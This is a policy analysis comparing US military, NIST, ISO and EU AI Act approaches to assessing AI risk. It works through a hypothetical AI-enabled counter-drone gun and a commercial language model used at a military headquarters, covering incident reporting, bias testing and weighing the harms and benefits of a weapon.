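The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains the main statutory duty on AI assessment. Section 1533 creates a cross-DoD team led by the head of the AI office. The team must assess DoD's major AI systems by 2028 and ends by 2030, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. The team must also write an assessment framework for the whole department. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2027 as the deadline and lists performance standards,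 testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use among the framework's contents.

The waiver board can't cancel these duties, because they are statutory. But the law orders DoD to write a framework without requiring every system to pass it. Unless DoD or Congress provides otherwise, the framework will be DoD policy, and the board may be able to waive its terms for a particular gun. DoD also began to aim for 30-day deployment in January 2026, about 17 months before the framework is due, so some systems may be deployed before it exists.

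DoD had 180 days to write a cybersecurity policy for AI and until 31 August 2026 to report on threats, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. Section 1532 of the same act bans AI from DeepSeek and from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Congress lets the Secretary waive the ban case by case, but only for certain purposes, including research and counterterrorism. Hegseth set no such limits for the board.

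### The proposal for reporting incidents

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a programme for reporting AI failures across DoD. Its draft is in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Staff would have to report both incidents and vulnerabilities promptly to one designated official, and the definitions are wide:

| Event at the airfield | How it would count |
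|---|---|
| The gun shoots down a helicopter | Incident, because it causes unintended harm |
| The gun fires in snow, which its approval forbids | Incident, because it operates outside approved limits |
| The classifier misses half the drones for a week | Incident, because performance falls materially |
| The operator catches a wrong label on an air ambulance | Incident, because it could have led to significant harm |
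| Engineers find that the training images contain no snow | Vulnerability, because it could create a safety risk |

The fourth row is the most valuable for safety because near misses are much more common than shootdowns. If 50 airfields used the same classifier and each had one near miss a year, the official who received all 50 reports would notice a pattern that staff at any one airfield would not.

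The official would sort each report by whether it needs a local, programme or DoD-wide response. Only a DoD-wide response requires a written plan and proof that any fixes are in place before people continue to use the system. An official under pressure to keep the gun running could avoid these requirements by calling a problem in the shared classifier a programme matter. Congress could prevent this by requiring the same proof for any weakness that might kill somebody.

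The draft protects people who report in good faith from retaliation "on the basis of that report alone". The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), says this may be less protection than contractors would like. It also says that no comprehensive federal programme of this kind exists, and that companies might hesitate to show DoD unfinished models if they had to report every weakness. That is a real drawback, but DoD could reduce it by setting a higher threshold for reporting problems found in early development than for those found in the field.

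The same draft calls for updating Directive 3000.09 to cover AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, as well as autonomous weapons. The update would cover the classifier in mode A, which is now exempt from the senior review. Another provision would create a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, so the subcommittee evidently wants faster deployment as well as more oversight.

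None of this was law in early December 2026. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Both chambers released versions that day and still had differences to resolve, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

The May draft is an unreliable guide to the final act. The 8 December text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), changes the heading of a section on research budgets from "review and certification" to "review and guidance". It also has a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones, a description that fits the gun in mode B.

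The gun's programme could require near-miss reports without waiting for Congress. It could put the requirement in its contract with the company and in the airfield's operating procedures, using the definitions in the May draft.

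## Comparison with civilian AI risk frameworks

The company that makes the gun's classifier may also sell image recognition to ports and farms. If those customers expect it to follow a civilian risk framework, the company will already have risk documents when it comes to DoD. Some of them will be useful in assessing the gun, but none of the civilian frameworks was written for weapons.

### The NIST framework

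The main US framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and applies to any sector. It consists of 72 short statements of what an organisation should have in place, grouped under four functions:

- **Govern:** The organisation decides how it will manage AI risk, who is responsible and how much risk it will tolerate. The gun's company would name the executive who answers for the classifier.
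- **Map:** Staff describe the system's purpose, users, surroundings and limits, and list the ways it could help or harm people. They would write down here that the airfield has snow.
- **Measure:** They test the system and track the risks they have listed, for example with a winter test.
- **Manage:** They decide whether to go ahead, deal with the worst risks first and plan for incidents. They might approve the gun for summer only.

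Most users of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework start with the Govern function and then move to Map, but staff can apply the functions in any order and should repeat them throughout a system's life. Map, Measure and Manage largely overlap with the eight steps in MIL-STD-882E. Govern goes beyond those steps because it applies to the whole organisation, not just one programme.

Two of the 72 statements would improve a military assessment straight away. One is that staff consider workable alternatives that don't use AI, perhaps a jammer for the airfield. The other is that they record any risk they can't measure.

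NIST also notes that being unable to measure a risk doesn't show that the risk is high or low. That is more accurate than MIL-STD-882E's rule, which counts unfinished checks on the most critical software as a High risk, but the military rule brings the gap to a senior official's attention. Under NIST's framework, a company could record that it doesn't know how the classifier behaves in snow, and the record might never reach anyone senior.

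In 2023, NIST deferred evaluating whether its AI Risk Management Framework makes AI more trustworthy, so the framework's popularity is not evidence that it works.

The framework's text is also changing. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the web edition of *AI RMF 1.0* (NIST, 2023). On 9 December 2026, NIST released a draft successor for public comment, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" (NIST, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST had already used for AI systems in a November draft on attacks against machine learning (NIST, 2026). The new framework's emblem shows the same four functions. Version 1.0 is still the latest final version, and a programme that relies on it for guidance on bias should check how much of that guidance the final successor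 keeps.

Organisations can adapt NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* to a particular setting by writing a "profile". NIST's status page for the framework lists a July 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for one on critical infrastructure. DoD's voluntary scoring method, DAGR, already draws on the framework. A profile for weapons could go further and take its risk tolerance from the matrix in MIL-STD-882E, which would fill the framework's largest gap, the lack of a set risk tolerance.

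### The ISO standards

ISO 31000, the general international guide to risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An organisation sets the scope and its own criteria, identifies its risks, analyses them and compares them with the criteria. It then treats the risks that are too high. Throughout, it consults the people concerned, keeps records and reviews the results. The current edition, from 2018, gives only guidance, so nobody can certify an organisation against it.

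ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so the possible death of a helicopter crew counts as a risk only insofar as it affects somebody's objectives. The same method would work equally well for a company whose only objective was to deliver on time, although any responsible company also aims to avoid killing people.

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies ISO 31000 to AI and follows its structure. Its annexes suggest objectives to consider, such as fairness, privacy, robustness and safety, and common sources of risk, such as poor training data and a high level of automation. These are useful prompts, and would probably help a team that had never thought about data quality find the missing winter images. But the standard sets no limits, and ISO/IEC 5338, the AI life-cycle standard, doesn't treat it as a safety or security standard.

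ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) contains requirements, so an outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. The organisation must run a management system for AI, with a policy, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular improvement. It must compare its safeguards with a list of 38 controls and justify any control it leaves out. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies.

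ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) explains how to carry out that last assessment. Staff describe the system, its data, its model, where people will use it and whom it could affect. They then record the likely benefits and harms, including harms from failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The organisation decides which uses are sensitive enough to need closer review.

A contractor is likely to mention its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a bid. The certificate is evidence that the company has a process for assessing AI risk and follows it. Because the auditor examines the organisation and may never see the weapon, the certificate does not show that a gun's classifier can recognise a helicopter.

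### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a law. The text as adopted, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), puts AI into classes, mostly by use:

| Class | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; manipulation that causes serious harm | Nobody may sell it or use it |
| High-risk | Safety components of regulated products such as lifts; listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other duties |
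| Transparency duties | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must be able to tell that AI is involved |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Hardly any specific duties |

General-purpose models have their own rules, with extra duties for the most capable ones.

Article 9 applies to the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which incorporates the amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires a risk management system, and the provider has to keep it running for the system's whole life. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. It has to:

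1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended
2. estimate those risks, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse
3. add any risks that come to light from monitoring after the sale
4. adopt measures against them, until it judges the remaining risk acceptable

The provider first removes or reduces risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then adds safeguards against those it can't remove, and then informs and trains users. This order of preference is close to the one in MIL-STD-882E, so engineers who have followed one could reuse much of their reasoning under the other. The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", in the wording reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm.

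The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July and warns companies not to mistake it for a general pause.

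### Where the civilian rules stop

The EU AI Act does not apply to an AI-enabled gun at a European military airfield. *Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, from the Act's preamble, gives the reasons. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and defence comes under public international law, which the legislators considered the better framework for the use of lethal force. This explains why the EU left weapons alone, but it doesn't fill the space. The law of war governs whom a commander may attack. It contains no equivalent of Article 9, and nothing in it fixes how many winter images a classifier needs.

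The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. The Act would normally apply if a police force used the same gun to protect a civilian airport, though officials might argue that the purpose was national security. A post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog argues that national and public security are hard to tell apart in practice and that the Act doesn't adequately address this.

Even at the civilian airport, the gun would not clearly be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include shooting at aircraft. A list can omit a deadly use that nobody expected. MIL-STD-882E handles this better because it classifies any hazard that could kill somebody as Catastrophic, whatever the system is for.

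The United States makes a similar distinction for its own agencies. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, keep it under human oversight and offer a way to appeal. But the memorandum doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system. By statute, that term includes equipment integral to a weapon and systems for commanding forces, but excludes systems for routine administration, such as payroll and personnel management.

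The memorandum therefore does not cover the gun, but it might cover a program that helps the airfield's personnel office choose whom to promote, so an armed force can have two sets of AI rules in the same building.

### The frameworks side by side

| | MIL-STD-882E | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 23894, 42001 and 42005 | EU AI Act, Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms that count | Death, injury, illness, and damage to property or the environment | Also rights, organisations and society | Effects on objectives (23894); on individuals, groups and societies (42005) | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
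| What staff assess | A system and its hazards | A system in its context, and the organisation | The organisation (42001); a system and its uses (42005) | A high-risk system |
| Scale | Fixed matrix | None | None | None, but thresholds before testing |
| In place of a ConOps | Usually a separate ConOps | Statements under Map | The description of intended uses in 42005 | The provider's stated "intended purpose" |
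| Phases | Tasks matched to five phases | Functions repeat at any stage | Processes repeat | Continuous, including after sale |
| Who accepts the risk | A government official, by risk level | The organisation's leaders | Designated managers | The provider |
| Force | Contract or DoD policy | Voluntary | Voluntary, unless a contract or law adopts them | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028, with the military excluded |

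**Harms.** Suppose the gun's cameras also film a street in the town and keep the pictures for a year. Nobody is hurt and nothing breaks, so there is no mishap to rate under MIL-STD-882E. Under NIST's framework, the filming would be a privacy risk, and under the EU Act, if it applied, a risk to fundamental rights. Kapusta and colleagues found that much of the literature on safety and risk was designed only for direct physical harm to people, and that AI developers often ignore that literature. Their framework for DoD combines military risk terms with NIST's definition of an AI system, so military and civilian assessments can share a vocabulary.

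An advantage of the narrow military list, though, is that engineers can agree on whether a helicopter crashed. They would find it much harder to agree on how severe the harm from a year of filming is, and if both went into one matrix, arguments about the filming could take time away from assessing the risk of crashes.

Military engineers and EU providers both assess a single product, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certification assesses a company. A careful company can still make a bad classifier, so a programme office would be wrong to accept the certificate in place of test results. The certificate is more useful after fielding, when the company retrains the classifier and DoD can't monitor every step.

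NIST's framework doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance, so a company could follow it in full and still call a 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing a helicopter crew "tolerable". Under DoD's example bands, that chance is Probable and the risk is High. DoD's matrix has serious faults, but it at least stops each company from defining "High" for itself.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act has the better rule on timing because it requires providers to define their thresholds before testing. MIL-STD-882E sets no deadline for choosing the exposure on which a risk rating is based.

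**The concept of operations.** NIST spreads the contents of a ConOps over several statements under Map, where staff record the purposes, the types of user, the settings, the limits of what the system knows, how people will oversee it and how skilled operators must be. A good ConOps for the gun would satisfy most of these statements. The European "intended purpose" is narrower. The provider writes it, in its instructions and sales material, and has a reason to state it narrowly, since a narrow purpose has fewer risks. In the military, the people who will use the gun normally write or at least shape the ConOps.

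The EU AI Act requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which limits their ability to dismiss a risk by prohibiting the use that causes it. An instruction such as "do not fire in snow" would not be enough if the provider could foresee that a crew under attack would fire in snow anyway. A military concept of operations (ConOps) should also address foreseeable misuse. A short list of the ways a tired or frightened crew is likely to break the rules would be more useful than another page of rules.

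The AI life cycle in NIST's framework includes a stage for collecting and processing data, and the problem of the missing winter images would clearly fall there. But users can carry out the framework's functions in any order, and it sets no deadline for finding the gap, whereas a military phase can set one.

In all three civilian schemes, the organisation that makes or uses the system decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The DoD official who makes this decision also wants the weapon, but the users must sign off on High and Serious risks too. This second signature is a safeguard that a company assessing its own system lacks.

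The civilian frameworks do more for people outside the organisation. Under NIST's framework, organisations consult affected communities as far as their risk tolerance calls for it, and set up a way for those communities to report problems and appeal. DoD's process gives the air ambulance service near the airfield no such way to do either. A telephone number and a yearly meeting with the safety staff would cost very little, and would be useful because the service would know about a new hospital before the airfield did.

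Of these texts, only the AI Act is itself a law, and it does not cover the gun. DoD could still require the company by contract to provide an ISO/IEC 42005 assessment, as it does with a hazard analysis.

### Harm that a weapon is meant to do

Civilian safety engineers generally assume that less risk is better, but a gun with no risk of harming anything would be useless. Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig with a background in automated car safety, start from this problem in *Managing Inherent Risk*. Their example is a missile system that protects a civilian area from air attack.

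They separate three kinds of risk:

1. **Unintended harm that the system causes**, such as an accident in storage or a missile that launches by itself. Designers should reduce this risk, as they would in a car.
2. **Intended harm that the system causes** to an object that poses a threat. Commanders manage this through military decisions and the law of war, and safety engineers leave it out.
3. **Harm from the outside threat.** The system doesn't create this risk but changes it, so planners have to compare a world with the system against a world without it.

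Braun and colleagues argue that the third kind justifies the first. There would be little reason to put missiles near houses if nobody were likely to attack, but when there is an attacker, a system that adds some danger may still leave people safer. They think honest public discussion of this balance would help people accept such systems. They also recognize that the balance can get worse in ways a designer doesn't control, because a deployed system may become a target or contribute to escalation.

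MIL-STD-882E covers the first kind of risk, excludes the second and has no way to account for the third. Officials consider a weapon's benefit only when deciding whether to accept its risk. Braun and colleagues would have it considered earlier, at the design stage. Their paper doesn't discuss learned classifiers, so it is useful to check how well the three kinds of risk apply to the gun.

#### Debris from a correct shot

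In the example of the city under nightly attack, the gun correctly hits a drone and the wreckage falls on a street. The destruction of the drone is intended harm and any injury in the street is unintended harm, so one shot produces both kinds of risk. Braun and colleagues classify debris this way.

Suppose the gun hits 300 drones a year and the wreckage from one hit in 1,000 kills somebody, which gives 0.3 expected deaths a year. On DoD's matrix the severity is Catastrophic and the probability Frequent, so the risk is High. If the gun also saves 60 lives a year, as in the earlier estimate for the city, it saves far more people than it is expected to kill.

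Classifying debris as unintended harm also keeps it a safety problem that the designers must work to reduce. Nobody would have that duty if debris counted as part of the intended effect. The engineers might find, for example, that firing two seconds later would drop most of the wreckage in the river.

The word "unintended" is the weak point. The crew doesn't want to hurt anyone in the street, but they fire knowing that every hit will drop wreckage somewhere and that it could hurt someone. The engineers can treat this as a mishap and reduce the risk, while the commander's lawyer has to ask whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Both are right to consider it, but dividing risk into three kinds doesn't show how to combine their answers.

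#### A wrongful firing

Suppose the classifier labels an air ambulance hostile, the operator confirms the label, and the gun shoots it down. Every part worked, and the operator meant to destroy that object. Someone who considered only intention might call this intended harm and leave it to the law of war.

The definition avoids the mistake by counting harm as intended only if the object harmed poses a threat. An air ambulance poses no threat, so the shootdown is unintended harm and the engineers have to reduce it. This classification depends on the threat condition, which is lost if the definition is shortened to "intended harm".

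A teenager's drone that strays over the runway is harder to classify. The teenager means no harm, but a landing aircraft might hit the drone. Whether it "poses a threat" depends on facts that the crew may learn only afterwards, if ever. The programme therefore could not count its wrongful firings reliably, and it should add a third column to its records for cases it can't decide.

The scheme fits least well when an enemy deceives the classifier so that the gun fires on an airliner, because the gun does the harm but the enemy intends it. Braun and colleagues say that risk from an attack on a system can't be attributed to the system, yet they still expect developers to protect against it. They also exclude cyberattacks from the third kind of risk. Deceiving the classifier with a bright lamp isn't exactly a cyberattack, nor is it the threat that the gun was built to stop. It seems best to record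 this case in the register as unintended harm, since the gun's designers are the people who can guard against it.

#### A failure to fire

In the last case, a drone gets past the gun and kills two mechanics. A functional hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E would list "no label" as a failure, but the deaths don't fit the definition of a mishap well because the enemy intended them. Under the three kinds of risk, the deaths are harm from the outside threat, which the gun failed to reduce.

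A gun that stops half the drones has not caused the deaths from the other half, so it seems right not to rate those deaths as a hazard of the gun. Doing so would make almost any defence look lethal.

But the comparison has to include how people behave once they have a gun. Suppose that without it, the airfield keeps its aircraft in hangars, and two of every 100 drones hit an aircraft. With the gun, the commander feels safe and parks the aircraft outside. The gun stops 90 of every 100 drones, but five of the other ten hit an aircraft, so hits rise from two to five. A planner who held everything else constant would have recorded a 90% improvement.

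#### One setting, two kinds of risk

The second and third cases are connected because many classifiers produce a score, and engineers choose the score above which a track counts as hostile. Lowering that threshold leads to fewer missed drones but more wrongful firings.

If a lower threshold in the city let the gun prevent 55% of drone deaths instead of 50%, it might also double the number of wrongful firings. With 120 drone deaths a year, the change would save about six more people and add about 0.2 expected deaths from the extra danger to helicopters. At the peacetime airfield, where drones have killed nobody, the same change would double the danger to aircraft for almost no gain.

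Separate safety and performance documents hide the trade-off between wrongful firings and missed drones. A safety engineer who saw only the wrongful firings would always raise the threshold, while a performance engineer who saw only the missed drones would always lower it. The balance that Braun and colleagues propose puts both errors in one document, which may be its most useful feature for AI. They worry that a system takes decades to develop and may face a very different security situation from the one its designers assumed. But a threshold takes only a minute to change, so the ConOps should specify who may change it and on whose authority.

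#### Who is on each side of the balance

Koopman and Widen warn of "risk subsidy", in which a good overall result hides unacceptable behaviour in particular conditions. Braun and colleagues answer that their balance differs because it weighs the benefit against the collateral damage within the same scenario, rather than adding them up over everything the system ever does.

That answer is incomplete because the three kinds of risk don't identify who benefits and who is harmed. Within a single attack, the drones may be heading for a barracks while the wreckage falls on a suburb, so the defence protects soldiers but endangers residents. A total of lives saved would be the same if the two groups changed places. The paper notes that the people whom a defence system endangers may not be the people who decide on it. A balance sheet for the gun should therefore list the groups separately, with the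 expected gain and loss for each.

According to the paper, the harm from the threat is also the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on what an enemy will do. The official should therefore see the balance under both a mild and a severe forecast of attacks, since the gun may be worth having only under the severe one.

Publishing the balance has limits too. Residents have a good claim to know where wreckage is likely to fall, but if the airfield also published how often the gun misses, and in what weather, it would help the attacker. For this reason, Braun and colleagues recommend only partial openness and leave the details to later work.

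### A commercial language model at a headquarters

The civilian and military approaches overlap when an armed force buys a product that was assessed for civilian use. For example, a headquarters with 200 staff might adopt a commercial language model to summarise reports, draft plans and write personnel evaluations.

The supplier will probably have done a good deal of work on risk already. According to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* (2026), NIST's generative AI profile lists twelve risks, including invented facts, harmful bias, loss of privacy, weak security and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The supplier may also hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If it sells the model in the EU, it has duties under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, though Article 9 of the Act applies to high-risk systems, not to a general-purpose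 model by itself.

All of this concerns the model as the supplier imagined people would use it. NIST warns that developers often don't know how others will use their systems, and that those who deploy a ready-made model may not notice that their use carries different risks. At the headquarters, several things could go wrong:

| Event | Supplier's civilian assessment | MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|
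| A summary contains an invented map reference, and shells land on friendly troops | Covers invented facts in general, but not this consequence | Covers it as a Catastrophic mishap |
| Summaries make detainees from one region sound more suspicious, and some stay locked up for longer | Covers bias in general, but probably not in detention reports | Doesn't cover it, because nobody is injured |
| Draft evaluations describe women as less fit for command | May cover it, because civilian employers have the same problem | Doesn't cover it |
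| An officer has the model sort soldiers by political opinion | The supplier's usage policy may forbid it | Doesn't cover it, because the officer means to do it |

The first row is the easiest to handle. The engineers can analyse the summary as a software function, grade its control over the guns and require somebody to check each map reference against the original report. The supplier's figures on invented facts would be a helpful starting point, though the error rate on artillery reports could be quite different.

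If a military headquarters uses an AI chat tool to draft personnel evaluations, and the drafts become a main basis for promotions, the civilian rules in M-25-21 could apply because personnel management is routine administration. The headquarters would then have to test for bias and offer a way to appeal. Staff might easily miss this, because planners use the same tool for work that is part of a national security system, which M-25-21 does not cover.

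The two assessments also miss the sorting of soldiers, but for a different reason. The supplier handles misuse mainly through its usage policy and by training the model to refuse some requests. DoD's January 2026 strategy calls for models free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. If the sorting is lawful, or if no lawyer has reviewed it, the supplier's safeguard may have been removed, and a safety standard concerned with accidents will not replace it. DoD can reasonably insist that a company should not decide what an army may lawfully do, but it then has to write its own list of forbidden uses, and someone has to check the logs against it.

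The detainees have the least protection. Their treatment is a military matter, so the rules for civilian agencies probably don't apply. The supplier is unlikely to have tested the model on detention reports, which are often secret. DoD's ethical principles call for minimising unintended bias but don't include a test for it. Wrongful detention isn't an injury, so it would get no severity category. Without one, it would have no risk level, and no official would have to sign off on the risk.

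Some of the missing work is simple. The headquarters could take 500 old detention reports, change only the detainee's home region and have the model summarise both versions. Two officers who don't know which version they are reading would then rate how suspicious each man sounds. If the ratings changed noticeably in 30 of the 500 pairs, home region would be affecting the model's summaries of up to 6% of the men. Some of those changes might be ordinary variation between one summary and the next, which the headquarters could measure by running the unchanged reports twice. The test might take a fortnight, but the supplier couldn't do it without the reports.

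An impact assessment modeled on ISO/IEC 42005 would provide a place to record such results, since it begins with the people a use could affect. The headquarters would have to write it because only it knows the uses. The assessment would also need an official with the authority to refuse a use. DoD's table of risk acceptance authorities could set that official's rank if a short list of rights, such as liberty and privacy, were added to its criteria for injury and financial loss.

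*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal. It argues that a new weapon must pass safety reviews and independent testing before it is fielded, while AI has no equivalent rules, even though DoD spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing in commercial AI. The claim that AI has no equivalent rules is overstated for AI in general, since DoD has a manual for testing AI-enabled systems. It is closer to the truth for language models, because the manual excludes generative AI.

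The proposal would have NIST, the national laboratories and the defence and intelligence agencies define a common set of hazard levels within six months, based on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Each level would have its own safeguards. Independent examiners would work inside the companies.

A shared scale would help a buyer who now has to compare each supplier's own categories. But its levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are dangers of the model itself. A model with the lowest hazard level could still write the unfair summaries, so the headquarters would need to run the test on the detention reports whatever level the examiners gave the model.
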